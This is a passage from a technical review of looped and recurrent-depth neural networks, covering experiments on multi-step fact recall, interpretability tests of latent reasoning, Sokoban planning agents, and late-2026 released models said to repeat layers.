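The most informative control has eight separate layers. It has the same effective depth and uses the same amount of computation as four layers run twice, but has twice as many layers in which to store facts. Its accuracy on facts it had never combined stayed at zero however long it trained, so a lack of depth or storage does not explain the failure. The network failed in the way the twelve-layer example predicts. On facts it had practised combining, the researchers could read the linking entity from the network's state at around layer 5. On facts it had never combined, they could read the entity only from layer 7, which left at most one layer for the second look-up, and the final answer never became readable.

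### Longer chains

The second experiment used 200 entities, ten relations and chains of up to 40 steps. Training began with two-step chains and added a step each time the model reached 95% accuracy. Models took far longer to find the rule than to extend it to longer chains. One model needed more than 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four steps, but very few additional updates to learn chains of up to 19.

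A model trained with six repetitions of its four-layer block learned chains of up to 13 steps and could solve chains of 17 steps when it ran for longer in the test. A second model, trained with eight repetitions, learned chains of up to 16 steps and reached 24. Some of this difference arose because the second model had trained on longer chains. When Kohli and colleagues trained both models on chains of up to 12 steps, the first reached 14 steps and the second reached 19.

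Stacks of 8, 16 and 24 separate layers use as much computation as two, four and six repetitions of the looped models. They learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth, and they could not solve chains longer than those in training. However, the looped models also struggled with longer chains until they got extra repetitions, and a fixed stack cannot use extra computation. The two-step experiment is therefore the fairer comparison, because both designs executed eight layers in it.

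An earlier version of the long-chain test greatly overstated what models could do. Models trained on chains of up to 40 steps appeared to solve chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues replaced parts of the network's state with states from other questions and found that only the last few relations affected the answer. In that dataset, a relation could lead from different entities to the same one, so each step left fewer possible answers and the last few relations almost determined the result. The researchers rebuilt the data so that no relation leads from two entities to the same one. The possible answers then no longer shrink with each step, and the model has to follow the whole chain. Other studies that report very deep reasoning should rule out the same shortcut.

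Even the valid results have limits. Too many repetitions reduced the model's confidence in the right answer, and feeding the input back in at every repetition did not fix this, although it had helped with mazes. The results also depended on the initial weights. Kohli and colleagues set some weights to zero so that the block initially changed nothing. With ordinary random weights, five runs of the same model behaved quite differently, and one gained nothing from extra repetitions. The tests also used a vocabulary of a few hundred or thousand symbols, each with one meaning, which is much simpler than natural language.

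### Storing knowledge and using it

A loop might help with such questions by fitting more facts into the same weights or by making better use of the facts already there. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations separately in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The same paper introduced Ouro, but these tests used models much smaller than Ouro.

One experiment measured how much information models can store, using generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 imaginary people, each with random details such as a birth date, university and employer. Because the details are random, one can calculate how many bits a model must hold to reproduce them. Models with 1 million to 40 million parameters stored about two bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times. A model with 10 million parameters would therefore hold about 20 million bits, and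 running its layers four times would not add any.

To measure how well models use learned facts, the researchers trained them to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, where every result is the remainder after division by 23. The model must have learned the small arithmetic tables and must apply them in the right order without writing out any steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the longest expressions in each training set.

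| Model | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 operations | Up to 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, run once | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

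All the looped models execute 12 layers, like the model in the first row. On the longest expressions, the model that runs three layers four times scored 57 points higher than the model with 12 separate layers, while storing a quarter as many layers. The model that runs six layers twice did no better than the one with 12 separate layers, so the advantage depends on how much of the network repeats.

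Zhu and colleagues also trained models on three-step questions about invented people, such as who taught the instructor of someone's teacher. A six-layer model learned the task from fewer different questions when its layers were run two or four times than when they were run once. The researchers suggest that sharing weights reduces the set of possible functions that training has to search, which would make a repeated procedure easier to find. This explanation is about training, and it doesn't necessarily require the finished model to run in a loop.

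### From small tests to language models

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, looked for the same split in language models trained on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. Their main baseline has 24 separate layers and a billion parameters. Each looped model stores between four and twelve layers and repeats them until it has run 24, so it uses the same amount of computation as the baseline. The figures are average scores in per cent, except for perplexity, where lower is better.

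| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions about a passage | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

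One of the simple reasoning tasks gives the model assignments such as a = 1, b = 2, c = a and asks for the value of c. In recalling facts, a model with 12 layers scores 8.2, one that runs 12 layers twice scores 9.3, and one with 24 separate layers scores 11.2, so looping closes 37% of the gap. In simple reasoning, looping closes 131% of the gap, which means the looped model scores higher than the 24-layer model. It does this even though it predicts text less well, as looped models usually do at equal computation.

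The mathematics result is less certain. When the researchers looped only the middle layers, leaving four opening and four closing layers outside the loop, the mathematics score fell from 34.3 to 28.3, slightly below the 24-layer baseline. This version had the same numbers of stored and executed layers as the one that looped all its layers, and it predicted text better. On simple reasoning it scored 56.5, well above the baseline.

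Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens, with a heavy share of code and mathematics. To test what the loop contributed, they trained a second model with the same architecture that ran its core only once. After 180 billion tokens each, Huginn solved 9.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the single-pass model solved 1.8%. Both could write out steps before answering. The models had the same training data and number of stored parameters, but Huginn executes 132 layers when it repeats its core 32 times, while the single-pass model executes eight. Huginn's higher score could therefore come from the looping itself or from the extra computation.

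The other scores also do not clearly show that Huginn's advantage is greater on reasoning than on recall. In Geiping and colleagues' own figures, Huginn led by 2.2 points on hard science questions and by 7.4 on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, although they describe the lead as especially large on the hard questions and small on SciQ. Giving Huginn a relevant fact raised its score on another science test by 11.0 points. Geiping and colleagues take this as a sign that it reasons well but has memorised little, but Pythia-12B, an ordinary transformer, gained 12.6 points from the same help.

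On the hard science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 repetitions when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 or more examples. The extra repetitions seem to help it use information in the prompt, but this result doesn't establish whether its internal states contain recognisable reasoning steps.

Ouro is the largest of these efforts by training data. Zhu and colleagues trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and both run all their layers four times. After further training to write out its reasoning, the larger version scored 76.4 on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 75.3 for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer with about three times as many parameters. The looped model uses less memory than Qwen3-8B but more computation, since it makes four passes through 2.6 billion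 parameters rather than one pass through 8 billion. The two models also learned from different data.

These reasoning versions score very low after one pass, which Zhu and colleagues take as confirmation that repetition is essential. But the models were trained to answer after four passes, so stopping them after one would lower their scores even if a better one-pass model were possible. A fair test requires a separate model trained to answer in one pass.

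Mu and Wang tested Ouro on two-hop questions. Each prompt described four people, four boxes and four colours, in lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then asked for the colour in Bob's box. Between the first and third passes, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 93.8% in the smaller version and from 65.3% to 99.5% in the larger one. Accuracy on single-step questions about the same scenes was already 95% or better after the first pass, so the later passes mainly helped to connect the facts. However, the facts were in the prompt, so the model did not have to find them in the right layer. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* notes that failures to combine stored facts do not extend to facts in the prompt. Mu and Wang's result therefore shows that extra passes help a model connect facts in general, but not that they help it find stored facts in the right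 layer.

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, started from already trained models instead. They took TinyLlama, a transformer with 22 layers, removed six, and trained the remaining 16 with a core of eight that repeats. This left about 700 million parameters, 73% of the original number, excluding the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. They converted a Llama and an OLMo model in a similar way, then trained the looped models and the original unlooped models on mathematical text with equal training FLOPs.

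The FLOP count includes the repetitions that only run forward, so all of the loops' training computation is counted. In all three cases, the looped model solved more mathematics problems than its parent. This is better evidence than Huginn's twin provides, because the looped models did better with equal training computation and fewer parameters. However, they can use much more computation when they run. With eight repetitions, the converted TinyLlama executes 4 + 8 × 8 + 4 = 72 layers, compared with 22 in the original.

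### Looping single layers and adding memory

If looping helps a model use knowledge but not store it, the model might also need extra storage. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 12-layer transformer of about 200 million parameters. Each layer could repeat up to three times and learned how much weight to give each repetition. The main comparison was with a model that had 36 separate layers and used the same amount of computation.

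The looped model predicted mathematical text 6.4% better than the 36-layer model, needing 1.687 bits per byte compared with 1.801. This comparison does not measure how many problems either model solved. On everyday knowledge, looping raised accuracy only from 47.7% to 50.1%, while the 36-layer model reached 52.3%.

The explanation for missed facts doesn't account for this gain in mathematics, because Frey and colleagues repeat each layer before moving to the next, so a result from layer 6 still never returns to layer 4. Repeating a layer may let it refine its output, which could be enough to help with calculation.

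The researchers then added memory banks, tables of learned vectors that a layer can search for relevant content. Each layer had its own 1,024 entries and all layers shared another 512, which added about 10 million parameters. The best version reached 51.1% on everyday knowledge and 1.616 bits per byte on mathematics. But the other two versions with memory scored 47.2% and 48.1% on everyday knowledge, below the looped model without memory. They differed from the best version only in how open the connection to the memory was at the start of training. The evidence that memory banks restore lost knowledge is therefore weak so far, and a 36-layer model with a similar number of added parameters still scored higher, at 53.5%.

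The table shows what each language-model comparison held equal.

| Study | Looped model | Unlooped comparison | Held equal | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunshi and colleagues | 4 to 12 layers, 24 executed | 24 layers, 1 billion parameters | Training text, computation | Unlooped model stores 2 to 6 times as many layers |
| Geiping and colleagues | Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | Same model with one pass through the core | Parameters, first 180 billion tokens | Looped model executes about 16 times as many layers |
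| Zhu and colleagues | Ouro, 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters | Released models such as Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | None of the main quantities | Data, training method and size |
| McLeish and colleagues | Converted TinyLlama, about 700 million parameters | The original TinyLlama, trained further | Training FLOPs, mathematical text | Looped model can use more computation per answer |
| Frey and colleagues | 12 layers, up to 3 runs each | 36 layers | Training text, computation | Unlooped model stores 3 times as many layers |

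### Similar gains without a loop

All these gains have a serious rival explanation. Training can start with a shallow transformer and make it deeper by inserting copies of some of its middle layers. The copies then train separately, so the finished model is an ordinary feedforward transformer. Developers first used this method to save computation, but a 2024 study of a version called MIDAS found that it also improved reasoning. A later version, LIDAS, copies the layers at the exact middle of the stack.

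*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares grown and looped models directly. The table shows average scores in per cent for the larger models, which were trained on about 400 billion tokens. The models in every row except the last execute 24 layers.

| Model | Layers stored | Facts from memory | Questions about a passage | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
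| Ordinary | 24 | 18.6 | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Grown with MIDAS | 24 | 18.4 | 28.8 | 15.9 | 40.9 |
| Grown with LIDAS | 24 | 19.1 | 29.8 | 18.2 | 48.0 |
| All 12 layers run twice | 12 | 15.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Only the middle 4 looped | 12 | 17.0 | 27.3 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| Ordinary, shallower | 12 | 17.3 | 25.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |

The model grown with LIDAS scored 13 points higher than the ordinary 24-layer model in simple reasoning, twice the gain from looping, and kept its factual knowledge. It also needed about 80% of the training computation. The improvement was much less reliable in smaller models with 360 million parameters, where LIDAS gained 1.5 points in simple reasoning and MIDAS lost 1.6.

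These figures also weaken the earlier evidence that looping helps with mathematics. Saunshi and colleagues found that a model with 12 layers run twice scored 34.3 on math word problems, while one with 24 separate layers scored 29.3. Kapl and colleagues compared the same layouts on much the same benchmarks, and the looped model scored 3.3 while the other scored 13.6. The two studies used different training text, and Kapl and colleagues did not tune the training settings for looped models. The only gain from looping that appeared in both studies was in simple reasoning.

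Saunshi and colleagues had found another way to get the benefit without a loop. They trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. Its simple reasoning score rose from 47.5 to 57.2 and its mathematics score from 29.3 to 36.4, and it predicted text no worse. But a weaker penalty lowered the simple reasoning score to 42.5, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

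### Recurrence at run time or a bias in training

Perhaps, then, training that favours reusable layers is what matters, and the finished model does not need a loop. The evidence for this is good but not decisive, because the unlooped models may still be doing something very like looping. In the model trained with the strong penalty, corresponding weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 (1 would mean they point in exactly the same direction), so the model comes close to running one block six times. Growing also copies any facts held in the middle layers into deeper positions, which could solve the missed-fact problem in the same way as a loop.

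Kapl and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects. Near the end of training, they gave an ordinary model and a LIDAS model the same text with extra mathematics, and trained some copies of each to run one block of four layers twice.

| Model | Simple reasoning, no loop | Simple reasoning, one block repeated | GSM8K, no loop | GSM8K, one block repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 40.9 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
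| Grown with LIDAS | 52.6 | 54.8 | 13.3 | 17.4 |

On simple reasoning tasks, growing the model during training added about 13 points, and repeating a block at run time added about two. On GSM8K, the two methods added similar amounts, and using both gave the best score. The bias from training therefore appears to explain most of the gain on simple tasks, while repetition may add something on harder ones. But repeating the block also made the model four layers deeper, and the comparison included no model with 28 separate layers to test whether depth alone would help as much.

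For a fixed number of steps, a loop and a stack of identical copies give the same answers, so the two should be compared after further training has let the copies change. Researchers could train a looped model on the invented facts of Kohli and colleagues until it combined them well, then copy its block into separate layers. They would continue training both versions on the same data with equal computation, alongside a grown model and an ordinary one of the same effective depth. The data for this later training would include new facts, but only in single-step questions.

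The test would then ask two-step questions in which the second fact is newly learned. The looped model can use that fact on every pass after learning it once. With separate copies, training might store the fact only in an early layer, which runs before the model has identified the linking entity. If only the looped model answered correctly, the layers would have to stay shared for as long as the model learns. If the separate copies and the grown model did equally well, the training bias would be enough.

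A second test would use chains longer than any in training and give each model extra repetitions of its middle layers. Kapl and colleagues found that extra repetitions can improve grown models that weren't trained to use them, in one case doubling accuracy at copying words, but that more than two often made the models worse. If, with equal computation, the looped model kept solving longer chains after the grown one had stopped improving, that advantage would come from recurrence at run time.

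## Checking what happens inside the loop

A higher score from extra repetitions at run time doesn't show what the repetitions did. A model that has to answer 2 × 3 + 1 without writing anything down might compute 6 in an early repetition and add 1 in a later one. Or it might guess 7 straight away and use the remaining repetitions to become more confident. Only the first method is a series of reasoning steps, and only the first gives much reason to expect that more repetitions will solve longer problems.

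To tell the two apart, researchers can decode the network's state after each repetition, measure whether the state settles, and alter the state to see how the answer changes.

| Check | If the loop works in steps | If the loop refines a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the state after each repetition | 6 appears first and 7 later | 7 appears early and becomes more probable |
| Measure when the state stops changing | Later for problems with more steps | At about the same time for short and long problems |
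| Replace a state that holds 6 with one that holds 8 | The answer becomes 9 | There is no reason to expect 9 |

### Decoding the state after each repetition

The final part of a language model converts a state into a score for every possible token. The logit lens applies this conversion to an earlier state, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as an intermediate result, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. A probe may learn part of the task itself, so it needs a control, such as the same probe trained on shuffled labels.

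Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. They told the model to give only the final answer and ran 16 repetitions on calculations with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. Huginn got only 19% right. The main analysis covers 67 correctly answered questions in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits.

If Huginn calculated in steps, the intermediate result should have risen in its ranking of tokens before the final result did. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few repetitions, and the final result ranked higher on average. In most examples the two swapped order at around the sixth repetition, and Lu and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. Extra repetitions also did little for school mathematics problems when the model could not write out its steps. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with four repetitions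 to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped rising.

This result shows little sign of reasoning steps, but it is weak evidence that there were none. The ranking analysis used only one of the four core layers in each repetition, so two steps within the same repetition would have looked simultaneous. The results also depended on how the researchers decoded the model's state. The logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse" when they applied it directly to the last core layer, but they got digits when they passed the same state through Huginn's closing layers first.

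A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, decodes a state after estimating how the remaining layers would transform it. Using it, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found readable concepts in both Huginn and Ouro. In Huginn, a concept that appeared by the second or third repetition stayed readable through all sixteen, but this was because the input was injected repeatedly, not because the recurrent state carried the concept. In Ouro, the concept disappeared at the start of each pass and the model derived it again. Being able to read an intermediate result therefore doesn't show that the loop carried it forward. The study describes both models as refining their answers. After three passes, Ouro's output already matched its final output for 92% of tokens.

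*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across eight models. In six of them, the model's top choice was already final after the first repetition for 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer. Huginn was slower, reaching 33% after the first repetition and 90% only after 8 to 11. These averages look like refinement, but they include every token of an answer, many of which are easy to predict. The few tokens that require a calculation could behave quite differently without changing the average much.

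Sesodia and colleagues found the clearest sequence of intermediate results in a much smaller model. They trained probes to identify each entry along a path through their ring of 16. When the model ran its four-layer block eight times, the entries on a four-arrow path became readable one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer appeared by layer 16 of 32. The researchers call this pattern a staircase. The model does not always advance one arrow per repetition, because its pace depends on how many repetitions it has.

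When the version with 32 separate layers learned the task at a lower learning rate, however, only the starting entry was readable in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate entries and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30. The network may have computed them all in those late layers, or it may have held the earlier results in a form that a linear probe can't read. With an extra training signal at layers 8, 16 and 24, the separate layers also formed a staircase, though an uneven one. So a staircase shows that a network has intermediate results, but not that it is recurrent.

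### Measuring whether the state settles

Once a loop's state has settled, another repetition doesn't change it and so cannot be carrying out another step. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 repetitions and measured how far each layer's state was from its final value. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model settled quickly, but the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro kept drifting.

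A settled loop can still have a different state after each layer. Suppose a block has two layers, one that adds 4 to a number and one that halves it. Starting from 0, the state goes through 4, 2, 6, 3, 7, 3.5 and so on, approaching a cycle between 8 and 4. The block's fixed point is 4, since it turns 4 back into 4, but the state keeps cycling inside the block. Blayney and colleagues found cycles of this kind in the models that settled. Each layer's attention pattern also became nearly constant from one repetition to the next.

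They then compared these cycles with the stages of processing in feedforward language models. In those models, some layers mainly mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for other tasks, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. To track the mixing, the researchers scored how evenly a layer spreads its attention, from 0 when all of it goes to a single token to 1 when it is spread equally over all earlier tokens.

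One pass through Ouro resembled a complete feedforward model from the Llama family, and the next pass repeated the same stages. The converted Llama repeated only the middle stages, because its opening and closing layers handled the others. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with a single pass, while Huginn resembled no known feedforward model.

Repeated stages are consistent with both accounts of the loop. They would appear if the model reprocessed its previous guess in each pass, and also if it looked up one fact per pass, such as first who performed *Imagine* and then whom that person married.

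The time a loop takes to settle is more informative, because a loop that works in steps should take longer on problems with more steps. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no difference across five levels of difficulty in mathematics problems. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the share of tokens whose state settled differed by less than 3 percentage points, and the average number of times the top token changed differed by less than 0.08. Harder problems may simply need longer written solutions, so this doesn't rule out step-by-step work on particular tokens. Huginn was an exception on plain arithmetic, where its top token changed an average of 1.3 times with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

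A state that keeps changing is not a sign of reasoning either. The basic Ouro models were trained with four passes, and when Olszowiec and colleagues ran them for six, the last two made them worse at predicting the text of a prompt. Blayney and colleagues studied this problem in small versions of Parcae that differed mainly in how strongly one repetition's state carries over to the next. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, the model's predictions and stages stayed steady far beyond 16 repetitions, the maximum in training, but with a factor of 1, both drifted. Stability makes extra repetitions safer, but Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling helps reasoning or restricts it.

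### Transplanting a state from another problem

Decoding can show that an intermediate result is present, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the result and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

In the pointer-chasing table, five arrows lead from 1 through 4, 6, 8 and 5 to 2. A loop that follows one arrow per repetition should hold 6 after two repetitions. Researchers can replace that state with one from a problem with a different table, where two arrows have led to 3 and five would lead to 7. The original table stays in place because the vectors of other tokens hold it. If the answer becomes 6, the loop has followed the remaining three arrows through the original table, from 3 to 1, 4 and then 6. If it becomes 7, the replacement state already contained the finished answer. If it stays at 2, the model did not use the part of the state that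 was replaced.

Sesodia and colleagues transplanted states between problems that had the same ring but different starting points, and report that the looped model does use its staircase to reach the answer. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, changed the problem itself. Each of their problems lists links such as "A is B" and asks which of two candidates lies at the end of a chain from a given starting point. They trained five variants of the same four-layer transformer on chains of three to six links:

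- The direct variant answers immediately.
- The chain-of-thought variant writes out the chain first.
- The pause-token variant processes six identical blank tokens before it answers.
- The full-latent variant produces six vectors, each from the one before, and can still consult the problem when it answers.
- The bottleneck-latent variant also produces six vectors, but has to answer from those vectors alone.

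The two latent variants are recurrent but not looped transformers, because each new vector takes up another position in the sequence, as a written token would.

On chains of seven to twelve links, the latent variants were the most accurate and the chain-of-thought variant was the least accurate. The other three variants had partly relied on clues. For example, the right candidate tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one, and reversing this clue strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token variants. These differences in method did not show in the good scores on the practised lengths.

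For the transplant, Cheng and Zhang swapped the ends of two links so that the chain led to the other candidate. They ran the model on both versions, copied one vector from the changed version into the original run, and let the model finish. In a step-by-step search, a change further along the chain should affect only later vectors, so a transplant should switch the answer only after the search has passed the changed link.

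The bottleneck variant behaved this way. Transplants increased the share of switched answers by up to 69.9 percentage points on chains of eight links with the change at the fourth. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent variant and absent in the pause-token variant. Cheng and Zhang did not run this test on the other two variants.

Unlike the full-latent variant, the bottleneck variant could not look at the problem again when it answered, so its six vectors had to contain the result of the search. The full-latent variant could leave some of the work until the end, when it could still use the original links to correct a transplanted vector. Its weaker result therefore doesn't show that it had no search algorithm. It handled long chains almost as well, and when the researchers compared its unaltered vectors with the stages of a search, they matched those stages in roughly the right order.

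The search reuses one operation across steps. Cheng and Zhang found an attention head that repeatedly looks up a link by its first item and retrieves the second. The head belongs to a group of eight components, out of 20, that alone matched 90.9% of the full model's choices on long chains. Without those eight, agreement was 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the search does not follow exactly one link per step. Six vectors were enough for chains of up to twelve links, and the bottleneck variant was about as accurate with five or seven.

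### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The best evidence for reasoning in a recurrent network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play the game through trial and error, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. The network has three layers, each a kind of LSTM that stores a separate vector for every square of the grid. The whole stack runs three times before each move, and its state carries over to the next move, so the network has recurrence over both depth and time.

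After training, Guez and colleagues forced the network to stand still for up to ten moves at the start of each level. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%, although the board had not changed. The same delay did not help a simpler LSTM without the grid layout. Extra time would help a network that plans, but it might also help one whose state takes a while to settle when a new level appears.

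Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for the plans themselves in a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but did far better than a probe that read the board directly.

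These predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid. The routes grow from both ends at once, and some change after reaching an obstacle. When the network had to stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate over the 15 extra runs of the stack.

Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route to its target. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. When they did this at the third layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases for walking and 80.6% for pushing. With random vectors of similar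 size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the planning process to individual weights. The network they studied stores 96 numbers for each square across its three layers, and 59 of these represent parts of planned routes. When the researchers erased the values these 59 carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route numbers reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of erased values doesn't explain the difference.

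The weights show how a route grows. Activity that represents "push right" on one square spreads to the next square on the right, and other weights allow the route to turn. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network uses the same weights on every square and in every run of the stack. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to multiply the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which allowed a network trained on 10 × 10 grids to solve a 40 × 40 level.

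Their results also show a weakness of probes. They succeeded in changing the player's next move in 20.7% of cases by adding probe vectors for the player's route, and in 53.2% by directly changing the numbers they had identified. The probes had also picked up numbers that merely correlate with the plan.

An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), tracked how the benefit of extra thinking time changed over training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network no longer needed the extra time there. A network that gains little from extra thinking time may therefore still be planning.

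### Feedforward networks also work in steps

None of this shows that planning requires a loop. Bush and colleagues applied the same probes to a feedforward network of 24 blocks that plays Sokoban. The planned routes for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the player up to about the sixteenth. In two of the four levels they illustrate, a successful plan had formed by the tenth block, and it seemed to grow from both ends, as in the recurrent network. Altering the plan in the first block also altered what the player did. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, closely resemble the findings that made the recurrent network seem unusual.

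The difference in performance was also small by the end of training. In experiments by Guez and colleagues, a large feedforward network solved 96% of new levels and the recurrent one solved 99%. But the recurrent network learned much faster. After 20 million steps it solved 80%, compared with 14% for the feedforward network.

Repeating the layers before each move was not essential either. A network with nine separate layers run once per move eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for a network with three layers run three times. Both networks carry their state from one move to the next. A feedforward network cannot do that, so it has to work out its plan again before every move.

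*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero. The network is a feedforward transformer with one vector per square. In positions where it found a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Intervening on the vectors for the squares of future moves had unusually large effects on the output, and some attention heads passed information between the squares of later and earlier moves.

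*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this depends strongly on the position. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead in determining the move. Finding an algorithm inside a network is therefore not enough to explain what the network does.

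Feedforward language models can also recall facts in sequence. Kohli and colleagues' eight-layer model did so for facts it had been trained to combine. Sesodia and colleagues cite several studies in which feedforward transformers spread a step-by-step search across their layers, although the transformers had difficulty learning to do this.

Even in a looped model, the first pass is a feedforward computation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that when Ouro was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it already favoured Paris after one pass, and later passes only maintained that answer. This is a poor test of two-step recall, though, since the model may associate the tower directly with Paris.

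### What would count as reasoning in the loop

*LoopVL* (2026), a study of recurrence in models that process images, distinguishes three findings: that a model's state changes, that the state contains an intermediate answer, and that this answer helps explain why the model succeeds. Much of the evidence on large looped language models shows only that their states change and that their predictions improve or level off.

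A convincing study would use a task with known intermediate results and no shortcut that gives the right answer without them. Before decoding anything, it would predict when each result should appear. Problems with more steps should need more repetitions, at least when they have more steps than one repetition can perform. The study would also replace one intermediate result with another and check that the model continues to the answer that follows from the replacement.

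A feedforward network could pass most of these tests too. To attribute a network's reasoning to its loop, researchers also have to show that the same weights perform the same operation in different repetitions, and that further repetitions apply it again when a problem needs more steps. They should examine a feedforward network of equal effective depth with the same tools to tell which findings are specific to recurrence.

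The Sokoban agents come closest to this standard. Researchers have read their plans, altered them, and identified the weights that extend the plans at every run. The feedforward comparison is less complete, because nobody has analysed the 24-block network's weights in the same detail. Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck variant also meets much of the standard, but it is a tiny network trained on one artificial task.

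For large looped language models, decoding has so far pointed mostly to refinement. Questions about a described scene would test this more sharply. Suppose researchers tell a model that Bob has box D, that box D contains blue and that box A contains red, then ask which colour is in Bob's box. If they replace the intermediate result "box D" with "box A" between two passes, a model that reasons in steps should answer red. If the question instead refers to Bob only as Alice's brother, the answer should take longer to appear, because the model has one more link to follow.

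## Judging claims about large released models that use recurrence

A buyer or a journalist usually can't replace one of a commercial model's intermediate results with another. They have the developer's announcement, some benchmark scores and perhaps a price list. Between September and November 2026, three companies released large models that reportedly repeat some of their layers: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini and GLM-5.4 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

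The amount of public detail about these models varies a lot. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) takes layer numbers from Z.ai's own diagram, and TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* takes them from the developer's model card. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of Astra's network. OpenAI said it would share more about the architecture later, so the first row of the table is mostly empty.

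| Model | Layers that repeat | Runs | Layers stored | Layers executed | Test of the loop | Held equal in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | A portion of the network | – | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.4 | 27 to 54 | 2 | 78 | 106 | A smaller model with and without the loop | Parameters |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Middle 12 | 3 | 24 | 48 | A sister model run with different numbers of passes | Weights, and therefore training |

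### GPT-6 Astra and its score on ARC-AGI-3

The technology publication The Information first reported Astra's loop at the start of September. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping. Their reply confirms that Astra uses some looping, but it isn't enough to work out the model's effective depth.

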